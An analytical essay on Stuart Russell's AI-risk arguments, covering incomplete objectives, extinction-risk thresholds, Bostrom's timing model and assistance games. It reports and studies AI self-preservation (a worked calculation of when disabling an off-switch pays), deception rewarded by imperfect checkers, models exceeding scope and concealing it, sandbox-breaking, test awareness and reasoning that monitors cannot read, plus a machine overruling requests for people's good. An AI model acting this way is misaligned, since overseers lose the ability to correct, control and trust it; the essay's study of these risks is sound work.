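Suppose a hospital schedules appointments with software whose objective is to fit in as many patients as possible. Each appointment lasts 20 minutes, half for examining the patient and half for talking. If the software can shorten appointments by only one minute, the doctors see about 5% more patients and hardly anybody minds. If it can shorten them by any amount, it removes the talking and doubles the number of patients, because its objective doesn't include talking. The objective was incomplete from the start, but it did little harm until the software had more power, so a cautious trial of the weaker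 version would have looked like a success.

Today's language models make this worry seem dated because they have learned from human writing what people usually mean, without anyone listing every exception. If you asked one to turn everything you touched into gold, it would probably warn you that your food would turn to gold too. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a system that took orders too literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. A hospital, for example, would soon notice that its doctors had stopped talking. This is a good answer to the Midas story. It doesn't help with a system that understands what people mean but has acquired a different objective in training.

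### Objectives nobody wrote down

Russell thinks this newer problem is worse in one respect, because Midas knew what he had asked for. He compared the developers of language models to the first person who left fruit out in the sun, came back weeks later to find it had fermented, and enjoyed getting drunk without knowing how it worked.

On the podcast, Russell said that the systems do have objectives and we don't know what they are. He had been more careful in an interview with CNN (2023), saying "we don't know if they have their own internal goals that they've learned". The podcast statement is right if an objective is just an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about. An agent that works for hours on a program, correcting its errors until the program runs, has an objective in this sense. But it may not have the same objective in the next conversation. A model could be more like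 a collection of habits, some of which conflict, than a single-minded planner. Bad habits can do a lot of damage, but a system would probably need to pursue the same objective consistently to take control from people and keep it.

Training can easily encourage an objective that nobody intended. Suppose a model fails at a task and can either admit it or claim success. An admission scores 0. A false claim scores 1 if it gets past an automatic checker and 0 if it doesn't. The checker catches nine false claims out of ten, so lying scores 0.1 on average, which is more than honesty scores. Training will therefore push the model slightly towards lying, even though everyone at the company wanted it to be honest.

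The company could fix this by deducting more than one ninth of a point for every lie the checker catches. But if the next model is cleverer and the checker catches only half its lies, the deduction has to be more than one point. The company may not realize this, because it doesn't know how many lies the checker misses.

### Why not pull the plug?

According to the show notes carried by Black Country Radio, the programme explains why AI "won't be that easy to stop", but Russell mostly joked about the question. He said that a superintelligent machine would surely have thought of people pulling the plug, since it has watched all the films in which they try. That may explain how the machine would know about the plug, but not why it would try to stop people from pulling it.

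According to Quanta Magazine (2020), Russell argues that intelligent robots with goals of their own will pursue them ruthlessly and try to stop us from switching them off. A machine can't achieve its objective once it is switched off, so staying on helps it achieve almost any objective, and nobody has to build in a separate goal of self-preservation.

Imagine a machine whose only objective is to sort as many parcels as possible before a deadline. It sorts ten an hour. Each hour, a person might switch it off for good, and it would then sort nothing in that hour or afterwards. The machine can use its first hour to disable the switch instead of sorting. If nobody switches it off during that hour, nobody can stop it later.

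| Length of job | Chance per hour that someone switches it off | Average parcels sorted if it leaves the switch alone | Average parcels sorted if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 1% | 95 | 89 |
| 10 hours | 5% | 76 | 86 |
| 1,000 hours | 1% | 990 | 9,890 |

In a ten-hour job with a 1% risk, the machine does better by leaving the switch alone, because disabling it takes an hour. If the risk rises to 5%, disabling the switch is worthwhile. In the 1,000-hour job, disabling the switch makes the machine almost ten times as productive even at a 1% risk, because otherwise somebody will probably switch it off within the first few days.

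The numbers would be the same if the parcels were trees to plant or windows to smash. The machine doesn't need to fear death, but it does need to know about the switch, be able to disable it and choose whatever plan best serves its objective. Today's models don't reliably plan that way. The example also suggests that short jobs are much safer than long ones, but companies are trying to build agents that can work alone for longer.

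Russell's proposed design aims to give a machine an objective that leads it to accept being switched off, so that it has no reason to resist.

### Whether it matters if the machine is conscious

Russell also thinks a machine's competence can make it dangerous whether or not it is conscious, though people often tell him that consciousness is required. When he plays chess against his iPhone, he loses because the phone is better at choosing moves that achieve its objective, and he doesn't attribute the loss to consciousness. Likewise, gorillas would be no safer if humans did all the same things without being conscious.

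He is right about this, and it's also why words like "want" are less misleading here than they seem. Saying that a chess program wants to win is short for saying that it tends to find moves that beat you, whatever you do. You can predict that it will protect its king without deciding whether it feels anything.

Consciousness still matters to whether it would be wrong to switch a machine off. People's beliefs about consciousness could also affect control, even if those beliefs are false. Russell told Bartlett that some users become so attached to chatbots that they let the chatbots tell them what to do. He wants robots that don't look human, because a humanlike body gives people mistaken expectations about a machine's moral rights. Somebody who thinks a machine is suffering may be unwilling to switch it off, even if the machine does nothing to protect itself.

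### Drives that evolution gave us

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave humans and other apes that drive because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Machines didn't evolve this way, so however clever they become, they need not care about survival or status unless someone gives them those drives.

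In an online debate with LeCun that year, Russell replied that a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee has a reason to stop anyone who might switch it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off. Russell argued that it would have this reason even without a survival instinct or hatred of anyone. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

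Suppose the engineers of the parcel machine take LeCun's advice and deduct 10,000 parcels from its score if it disables the switch. Even in the 1,000-hour job, it now scores higher by leaving the switch alone. But it still gains from anything else that makes people less likely to use the switch, such as hiding its mistakes. The engineers can add a deduction for that and for any other loophole they think of, but they face the Midas problem again because they have to foresee every one. LeCun's safeguards may work well for a machine less resourceful than its designers. With a much more resourceful one, it would be rash to assume that the engineers had found every loophole.

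The evolutionary argument has another weakness when applied to language models, because their training data was written by people who did evolve. Russell thinks AI is picking up those people's survival instinct. If so, this mechanism differs from the one in the parcel example and may be easier to correct. Developers could train a model to stop imitating a fear of death, but a reason to keep running that comes from the objective itself would return whenever somebody gave the model another long job.

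Zador and LeCun's argument does rule out the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine will seek power merely because it is intelligent. A machine with a modest objective and a short deadline would gain little by taking over the world.

### Misbehaviour in tests

Russell told Bartlett that models in tests already choose their own preservation over human lives, but the researchers contrived those scenarios to force an extreme choice. A model might treat such a scenario as fiction, in which case its answer is weak evidence of what it would do to a real person.

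The AISI investigation makes that caveat less reassuring. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in simulations, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It had reasoned the same way during the original incident, when the people were real and could be harmed even if the model treated them as simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in one.

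### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorized scope and one about reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

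The Wall Street Journal had first reported the story earlier that day. According to Gangwar's summary, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026), people expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. So the model that was supposed to need less supervision was also less truthful about its work. These two problems make each other worse. If an agent exceeds its instructions but reports this accurately, people have a chance to correct it, which they lose if the agent conceals what it did.

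Russell said he wasn't surprised, according to InternetUA. He added that he first used the term "alignment" for this problem in 2014 and now regrets it. He thinks the word has led people to imagine a machine that matches human wishes perfectly, and to think they can align it once and then leave it to run by itself. He then discussed Midas, but Astra seems a better example of an objective that nobody wrote down. OpenAI presumably never asked for deception. Its training may have rewarded the appearance of success, as in the example of the imperfect checker, but that is only a guess.

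The episode is also evidence against Russell's suggestion that safety divisions can't stop a release. OpenAI found the problem in testing, before the public got the model, and cancelled the launch as a result. The setback was limited, since outside researchers were already testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Withholding a model also doesn't protect anyone from what it does inside the company, which Jain acknowledged when she said that development had to be safe both inside the company and outside it.

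### A good result that is hard to trust

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). One set of tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 overstepped its limits in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

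In December 2025 Russell said that companies seemed to be getting deeper and deeper into dangerous behaviour. These figures don't fit that description, since the newer model overstepped less than a tenth as often as Mythos 5. GPT-6.1 Astra got worse while Claude got better, so there was no steady trend in 2026, and more capable models don't automatically behave worse.

But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI tested a version of the model before its release and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

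Suppose a model behaves perfectly in all 100 of a tester's trials, but in 96 of them it considers that it might be in a test. If it behaves differently when it doesn't suspect a test, only the other four trials are evidence of what it would do then. A model that misbehaved half the time when it didn't suspect a test would still have a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four. To rule out such a model, the tester would need far more than 100 trials, or much more realistic ones.

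The low rating is less informative than it would have been for a model that couldn't recognize a test, and it is Anthropic's assessment of its own product. This doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was pretending. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and it may behave just as well either way. Even behaving better in a test wouldn't show that it was plotting something, since people also behave better when they think someone is watching, usually without any hidden plan.

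### Using AI to check AI

People will have help supervising clever machines, an advantage that gorillas never had. Developers already commonly use one frontier model to monitor another. The monitor reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, with the aim of stopping the agent before it causes harm.

Checking work is also often easier than doing it. If a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, a fairly simple program could check the proof, so mathematicians could trust the result without trusting the machine. Such checks could help people control machines cleverer than us, but few important decisions can be checked this way. No program can confirm that a company's strategy or a government's budget will turn out well for the people it affects.

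A monitor that is a capable AI can judge a wider range of work, but people then have to trust the monitor. Using several monitors helps only if they fail in different ways. If three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous action in 1,000. If they learned from similar data, they could all miss the same one in ten. The AISI investigation found similar faulty reasoning in models from different companies, so it would be unwise to assume that monitors' mistakes are independent.

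AISI reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. For example, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to a monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor can still see an agent's actions, but it may not be able to predict them in time to prevent them.

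### Looking inside the models

If a model's written reasoning reveals less, researchers can try to examine the network directly, which is called interpretability. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into components that people could make sense of and working out how those components interact. Success would have answered Russell's complaint that nobody knows what is going on inside the network, which he compares to a thousand square miles of fence.

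Lindsey, writing for the team on 3 December 2026, says its focus has shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but the team has made more progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on the models it runs for customers, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

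Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical safety problems and measuring the results.

Russell's claim that developers don't understand their systems was still broadly true at the end of 2026, but by then they could see some of how those systems worked. Anthropic made its change partly because it needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including when they tried to cover up what they had done. Partial understanding can be very useful for this. Doctors used general anaesthetics safely for more than a century without knowing exactly how they worked, by watching patients closely and learning the warning signs.

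But anaesthetists learned some of those signs from patients who died, and an anaesthetic doesn't behave differently when a doctor is watching. A tool that sometimes reveals a bad intention can't provide the advance proof of safety that Russell wants, because when it finds nothing, it may have missed something.

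## How much risk of extinction is acceptable

Russell wants developers to prove in advance that their systems are safe enough, and he has a numerical threshold in mind.

1. The heads of the AI companies put the risk of extinction at somewhere between 10% and 30%.
2. Society tolerates a nuclear meltdown only if it is extremely unlikely. Russell gave the limit as one in a million per year on The Diary Of A CEO and as one in ten million per year in The Times.
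3. Extinction is far worse than a meltdown, so its limit should be lower still, at about one in 100 million per year.
4. AI is therefore much too dangerous to develop in the way companies are developing it now.

He told Whitworth that AI systems were "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". On the podcast he said the companies needed to make them millions of times safer.

### What the company heads estimated

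Amodei gave his 25% estimate at an event in Washington on 17 September 2025, when Jim VandeHei, the head of Axios, asked for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Amodei said he hated the term, but put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He gave the other 75% to things going "really, really well", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. The two figures leave no room for anything in between, so he was probably speaking loosely.

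He gave no time frame, and he didn't say that "really, really badly" meant everyone would die. In 2023 he had put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%, including catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. His figure could therefore include a terrible war or a permanent dictatorship.

Russell told Bartlett that Musk's estimate of the extinction risk was 30%, but Whitworth and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* both report it as 20%. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Musk in March 2025 how likely killer robots were to annihilate humanity, Musk said 20%, or maybe 10%, within five to ten years.

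Whitworth attributes an estimate of 10% to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. But when Lex Fridman asked Pichai for his p(doom) in June 2025, Pichai called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" and gave no number. He added that people would work harder to prevent a disaster as it became more likely.

Altman doesn't seem to have given a percentage. In 2015 he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 he and Russell signed a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, according to The Decoder.

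Russell's first premise is weaker than it sounds, because only Musk, of these four, has clearly put a number on the risk of extinction. Amodei's number covers several kinds of disaster, and the other two have called the risk serious without estimating it. These are still extraordinary things for people to say about their own products.

### What nuclear regulators allow

Russell's nuclear figures are stricter than the real rules for meltdowns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants serious damage to a reactor's core to happen no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. For new designs, it wants a large release of radioactive material no more than once in a million years. Britain's regulator aims to keep the yearly chance of an accident at a nuclear site killing 100 or more people to one in ten million, though it may accept up to one in 100,000. Both of Russell's figures are therefore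 real targets, but for accidents that harm the public. A meltdown can happen without killing anyone, as one did at Three Mile Island.

The American goals apply to each reactor separately. The world has about 440 reactors, so if each only just met the goal for core damage, there would be a meltdown somewhere about every 23 years. The actual record is worse than the goal, with five large power reactors melting down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one for every 4,000 reactor-years. One was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima in Japan.

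A limit on extinction risk has to apply to all AI companies combined, not to each one separately as with nuclear reactors, because they all put the same human race at risk. If ten companies each kept their own risk to Russell's limit of one in 100 million per year, the total would be ten times that limit.

Correcting the nuclear figure doesn't help the companies much. On the podcast, Russell made the limit for extinction 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. Applying the same factor to the real American goal gives a limit of one in a million per year, which is still far below any figure the executives have given. A factor of 100 is also small, since extinction would kill about two million times as many people as the 4,000 whom the United Nations study estimated Chernobyl might eventually kill.

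Russell used a better comparison in pre-trial testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI on 2 December 2025, saying that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk "from asteroids and so on", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an asteroid or comet destroying humanity's future is about one in a million per century. That is about one in 100 million per year, the same as Russell's limit.

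This justifies the limit without relying on reactors, on the principle that no company should make extinction much more likely than nature already does. But asteroids are among the smaller natural dangers. Ord's estimate for all natural dangers combined, including huge volcanic eruptions, is 100 times his estimate for asteroids, so someone who accepts the principle could defend a limit of one in a million per year.

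In February 2026 Russell asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", according to NDTV. Nuclear regulators already do this by allowing minor accidents to be more frequent than serious ones. Extinction would have the lowest acceptable risk, whatever the exact limit.

### Russian roulette and the risk per year

In Russian roulette, played with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, the chance of dying is one in six, or about 17%. A 25% chance of extinction and Musk's 20% are both higher than that, while the 10% attributed to Pichai is lower.

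The image fits a single gamble, but Russell's limit is a risk per year. Comparing the two requires deciding how many years the executives' figures cover. If the yearly risk *p* stays the same, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A total risk of 25% over ten years means a 75% chance of surviving them, so *p* would be about 2.8%.

| Total risk | Period | Risk per year | Multiple of one in 100 million |
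|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 |
| 10% | 10 years | 1.0% | 1 million |
| 10% | 100 years | 0.1% | 100,000 |

Russell hasn't explained how he got his multiples, but a 25% risk of extinction over a decade would produce the "millions" he gave on the podcast. A 10% risk would produce the range he gave The Times, from 100,000 if it covers a century to a million if it covers a decade.

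The risk is unlikely to be the same every year. It would be close to zero until somebody built a dangerous enough machine, and then it would jump. If the whole 25% fell in one year, it would be 25 million times the limit. The choice of period changes this multiple enormously, but the risk is at least 100,000 times the limit in every version.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers as a group are less worried than the executives. In Grace's survey of late 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Researchers who considered only the next 100 years also gave a median of 5%. The averages were higher, between 14% and 19% depending on the question, because some researchers gave much higher estimates.

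A third group estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people failed to control AI, and its median was 10%. The 10% can't be right if the 5% is, because the 5% already includes disasters caused by a failure of control. Different people answered each question, but the discrepancy suggests that many gave an impression rather than a calculated estimate.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists spent months debating extinction risks with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The debate barely changed either group's estimates.

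Russell's argument holds even if the superforecasters are right. Their estimate of a 0.38% risk by 2100 is about one in 20,000 per year, nearly 5,000 times his limit. Anyone who thinks AI already meets the limit must put the risk thousands of times lower than they did. Some people do, either because they don't expect superintelligence or because they think killing everyone would be extremely difficult, as Vermeer argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

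### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Researchers had exchanged estimates of extinction risk for years before most people heard of them in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Axios reported that the post had more than 110 million views.

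Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, though it was "trying its best". His estimate is more useful than Amodei's because it specifies the outcome and the period. It comes to at least 1% per year, or about a million times Russell's limit.

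Many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or a marketing trick, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Marketing is a poor explanation, because Hubinger was backing someone who had just quit and called the company irresponsible. He could still be sincere but wrong about the number.

Axios also noticed that when researchers in a laboratory say 10%, they can mean they have very little idea what will happen. To the public, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators the following week.

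### Whether guesses can support a limit

The political scientist Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, describes what followed as a bidding war over the odds of doomsday. He distinguishes risk, where past cases show how often something happens, from uncertainty, where there are no past cases to learn from. Extinction is a matter of uncertainty, so a figure like 10% expresses how confident somebody feels. He doesn't object to such figures as long as nobody treats them like the odds in a lottery.

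Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, is more impatient. He defines risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that thing is. He complains that nobody has said precisely what the hazard is, since "AI" can mean almost anything. Nor, he says, has anyone specified which outcomes count as being as bad as extinction. The questions in Grace's survey don't specify those outcomes precisely either. A researcher who expected machines to rule over a healthy and growing human population could answer 50%, and someone who feared only extinction could answer 1%, without the two disagreeing.

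Narayanan and Kapoor took the objection furthest in a 2024 essay. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of earlier crashes, and a physicist can sometimes calculate a probability from a well-tested theory. Neither method works for extinction by AI, so only personal judgement is left, and nobody can find out who is good at judging an event that has never happened. They concluded that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

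Reactor risk calculations are based on better evidence. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once in 100 years, its backup pumps fail one time in 1,000, and the operators fail to fix the problem one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives one meltdown in a million years. Engineers can estimate the pumps' failure rate from the records of many similar pumps, but nobody has comparable records for superintelligence.

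But even this calculation can be badly wrong, because it assumes the failures are independent. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. The gap between regulators' goals and the record of meltdowns is a good reason to be cautious about reactor figures too.

Russell largely agrees with the objection. He testified that he couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates came from, but that nothing in them suggested a risk anywhere near one in 100 million. As with his demand for proof of safety, he thinks this ignorance counts against the companies, since they are the ones who want to build the technology.

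This is a good reply to anyone who treats the lack of a reliable estimate as permission to go ahead. It is a weaker defence of Russell's particular number, because hardly anything could pass the test. Safe operation alone would never be enough evidence, since you would need about 300 million years without an accident to be 95% confident that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million.

A builder could use theory instead, as physicists did before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. The physicists answered that cosmic rays had been hitting the earth with even more energy for billions of years without creating one that did. AI developers can't make a similar argument, because superintelligences haven't been arising in nature.

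Even a very good argument may contain a mistake. If one in 10,000 careful safety arguments turns out to be worthless, no single argument can show that the risk is as low as one in 100 million. A developer would need several independent arguments. In practice, Russell's limit therefore works much like the conditional ban in the statement he signed.

Not knowing the risk is a reason to study it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he didn't know how worried to be, and that this was partly why he had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average.

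### Bostrom's operation

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that we are all in the position of a patient with a fatal heart disease, who may sensibly agree to an operation that has a one in four chance of killing him. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, and a superintelligence that served us well might cure the diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette made by Russell and others, because someone who refuses to play is out of danger, while people would keep dying of disease and old age if the world gave up superintelligence.

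In his simplest model, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that if superintelligence succeeded, everyone's risk of death would fall to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries today, about 0.07% per year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, the average after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%. At Amodei's figure of 25%, the average is 1,050 years.

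Even if success gave people only 20 extra years, launching would still be worthwhile at any risk of extinction below 33%.

Never building superintelligence and building it today aren't the only choices, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting costs lives, because people go on dying at about 2.5% per year in his model. The risk at which it becomes best to launch is

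(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ is the death rate after a success, and *r* measures how fast the risk from a launch is falling. Here is what his model gives for a risk that starts at 25%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 25% |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.4 years | 1.0% |

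Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if safety research is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk is still slightly worse than Russian roulette. Reducing it to one in 100 million at that rate would take about 160 years, by which time everybody now alive would be dead.

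Bostrom also considers more complicated versions of his model, in which people care less about the distant future or researchers can test a system before launching it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real machine. His rough advice is to get to AGI quickly and then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before putting it to full use. He adds that a clumsy pause could do harm, for example by moving the work to less careful countries, and that his model doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

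The model's answer depends heavily on how much people value very long lives. Under the model, someone who thinks a successful launch would make the rest of their life *v* times as good should accept any risk below 1 − 1/*v*. That limit is 50% for someone who thinks 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40, and 9% for someone who thinks they would be a tenth better. Bostrom knows that few people would take a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and one version of his model allows for this, but the adjustment is mild. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström says he thinks most ordinary people would find it crazy to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

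Ordinary medicine, or AI systems built only for medical research, might slow ageing without a superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this could justify a much longer wait. Other critics have pointed out that superintelligence could leave people worse off than dead. If a few people controlled it and used it to enslave everyone else, this would count as a success in the simple model, with a very long life expectancy.

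### If future generations count

All of Bostrom's figures leave out people who haven't been born. He says so, and defers the question of future generations to later work. Häggström finds the omission striking, because Bostrom's earlier writing did so much to persuade people that the huge number of possible future lives matters. Häggström also fears that policymakers will remember Bostrom's conclusion and forget that it leaves out future generations.

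The same formula shows how much the restriction matters. Suppose the aim is to give humanity the best chance of a long future. Deaths from old age no longer count against waiting, because new people are born, so the only reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1% per year, and the risk from AI again starts at 25% and falls by 10% per year, the best wait rises from 2.8 years to about 31, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to 0.9%. If the only other dangers are natural ones, which Ord puts at one in a million per year, the best wait is about 97 years and the risk at launch is roughly one in 100,000.

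So counting future generations takes us much closer to Russell's caution, but by Bostrom's assumptions, more than half of the people alive today would die during a 31-year wait, including some whom a successful superintelligence would have saved. Whether the wait is worth those deaths depends on what we owe to people who don't exist yet, and philosophers have never agreed about that. Government policy doesn't settle the question either, because governments plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries but spend far more on current voters.

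Even these calculations don't produce a limit of one in 100 million, because at some point waiting becomes more dangerous than launching. Russell's number makes more sense as a rule for a company that wants a licence than as the best choice for humanity. A private company that risks other people's lives usually has to meet a stricter standard than a person risking only their own.

### If some patients refuse

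A patient can refuse surgery, but individuals could not opt out of superintelligence, which would affect all eight billion people and could benefit some while harming others.

Suppose again that success would give everyone 20 extra years. An 80-year-old who expects to live another eight years gains on average if the risk is below 71%. A 20-year-old who expects another 60 gains only if it is below 25%. At 30%, the figure Russell gave for Musk, a launch would lengthen the older person's expected life and shorten the younger one's. Bostrom recognizes this conflict and says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want an earlier launch. He adds that a society should hurry more if it gives extra weight to its worst-off members.

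People's views don't always follow their own life expectancy, though. Häggström is 58, and he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. A grandmother might turn down a bet that is good for her because it is bad for her grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people care about their parents and grandparents too, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. That seems doubtful, since many old people would give up years of life for a grandchild, but few would want a grandchild to do the same for them.

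Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The minority would still face the risk against their will.

Some of the benefits don't require putting everyone at risk. If a narrow AI system designs a new heart drug, the main risk falls on the patients who take it, and each of them can refuse. Such systems carry other risks, because a program that is good at designing drugs may also help somebody design a poison. But the more of Bostrom's cures they can deliver, the harder it is to justify a one in four chance of killing people who never agreed to the risk.

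## The safer kind of machine that Russell proposes

Bostrom asks how long to delay a launch while safety research makes it less dangerous. Russell would rather have developers build a different kind of machine. He is more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Russell told Whitworth that they see no way to make a superintelligent system safe, whereas he thinks it can be done by "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the companies aren't following.

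When Bartlett asked Russell whether he regretted anything, he said he wished he had understood earlier what he understands now, because researchers could then have developed safe systems.

### Three principles

In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives three principles for people who design AI.

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
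3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" here covers everything people care about, including how they want the distant future to go. "Behaviour" covers what they say, choose and complain about, and whether they try to switch the machine off.

Together, the principles are Russell's answer to the Midas problem. Nobody has to write down the right objective, because finding out what people want becomes part of the machine's job. On The Diary Of A CEO, he gave the example of a machine that doesn't know what colour we want the sky to be. It should leave the sky alone until it is sure we would prefer purple with green stripes. He compared this kind of machine to an ideal butler. It helps when it is fairly sure what people want, and otherwise asks or holds back.

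Bartlett thought it sounded more like a god. He said that if he asked such a machine to fetch his car keys from upstairs, it might refuse because he needed the exercise. Russell agreed that this was a real problem, but one for "version 2.0". He added that if people could not flourish alongside even perfectly designed machines, the machines would withdraw, perhaps staying available in case an asteroid was about to hit the earth. He compared this to parents deciding that children must tie their own shoelaces.

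That comparison should worry anyone who cares about human control, because a parent is in charge of the child. A machine that serves your interests will sometimes act differently from one that does what you ask. If the machines left after everybody begged them to stay, they would be overruling people, even if they meant well.

### The assistance game

Russell and three colleagues turned the principles into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game with two players, a person and a machine. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of

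- a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions;
- a set of possible preferences, each labelled by a parameter *θ*;
- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and *θ*;
- a probability distribution from which chance draws the first state and *θ*;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count.

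Only the person sees *θ*. On each turn both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

Because the person and the machine share a reward, the person gains by teaching. In one of the paper's examples, the person first makes two items in any mixture of paperclips and staples. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth *θ* to the person and a staple 1 − *θ*. Suppose *θ* is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a machine that took this at face value would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but a machine that interprets this as a signal makes 50 of each, worth 50.

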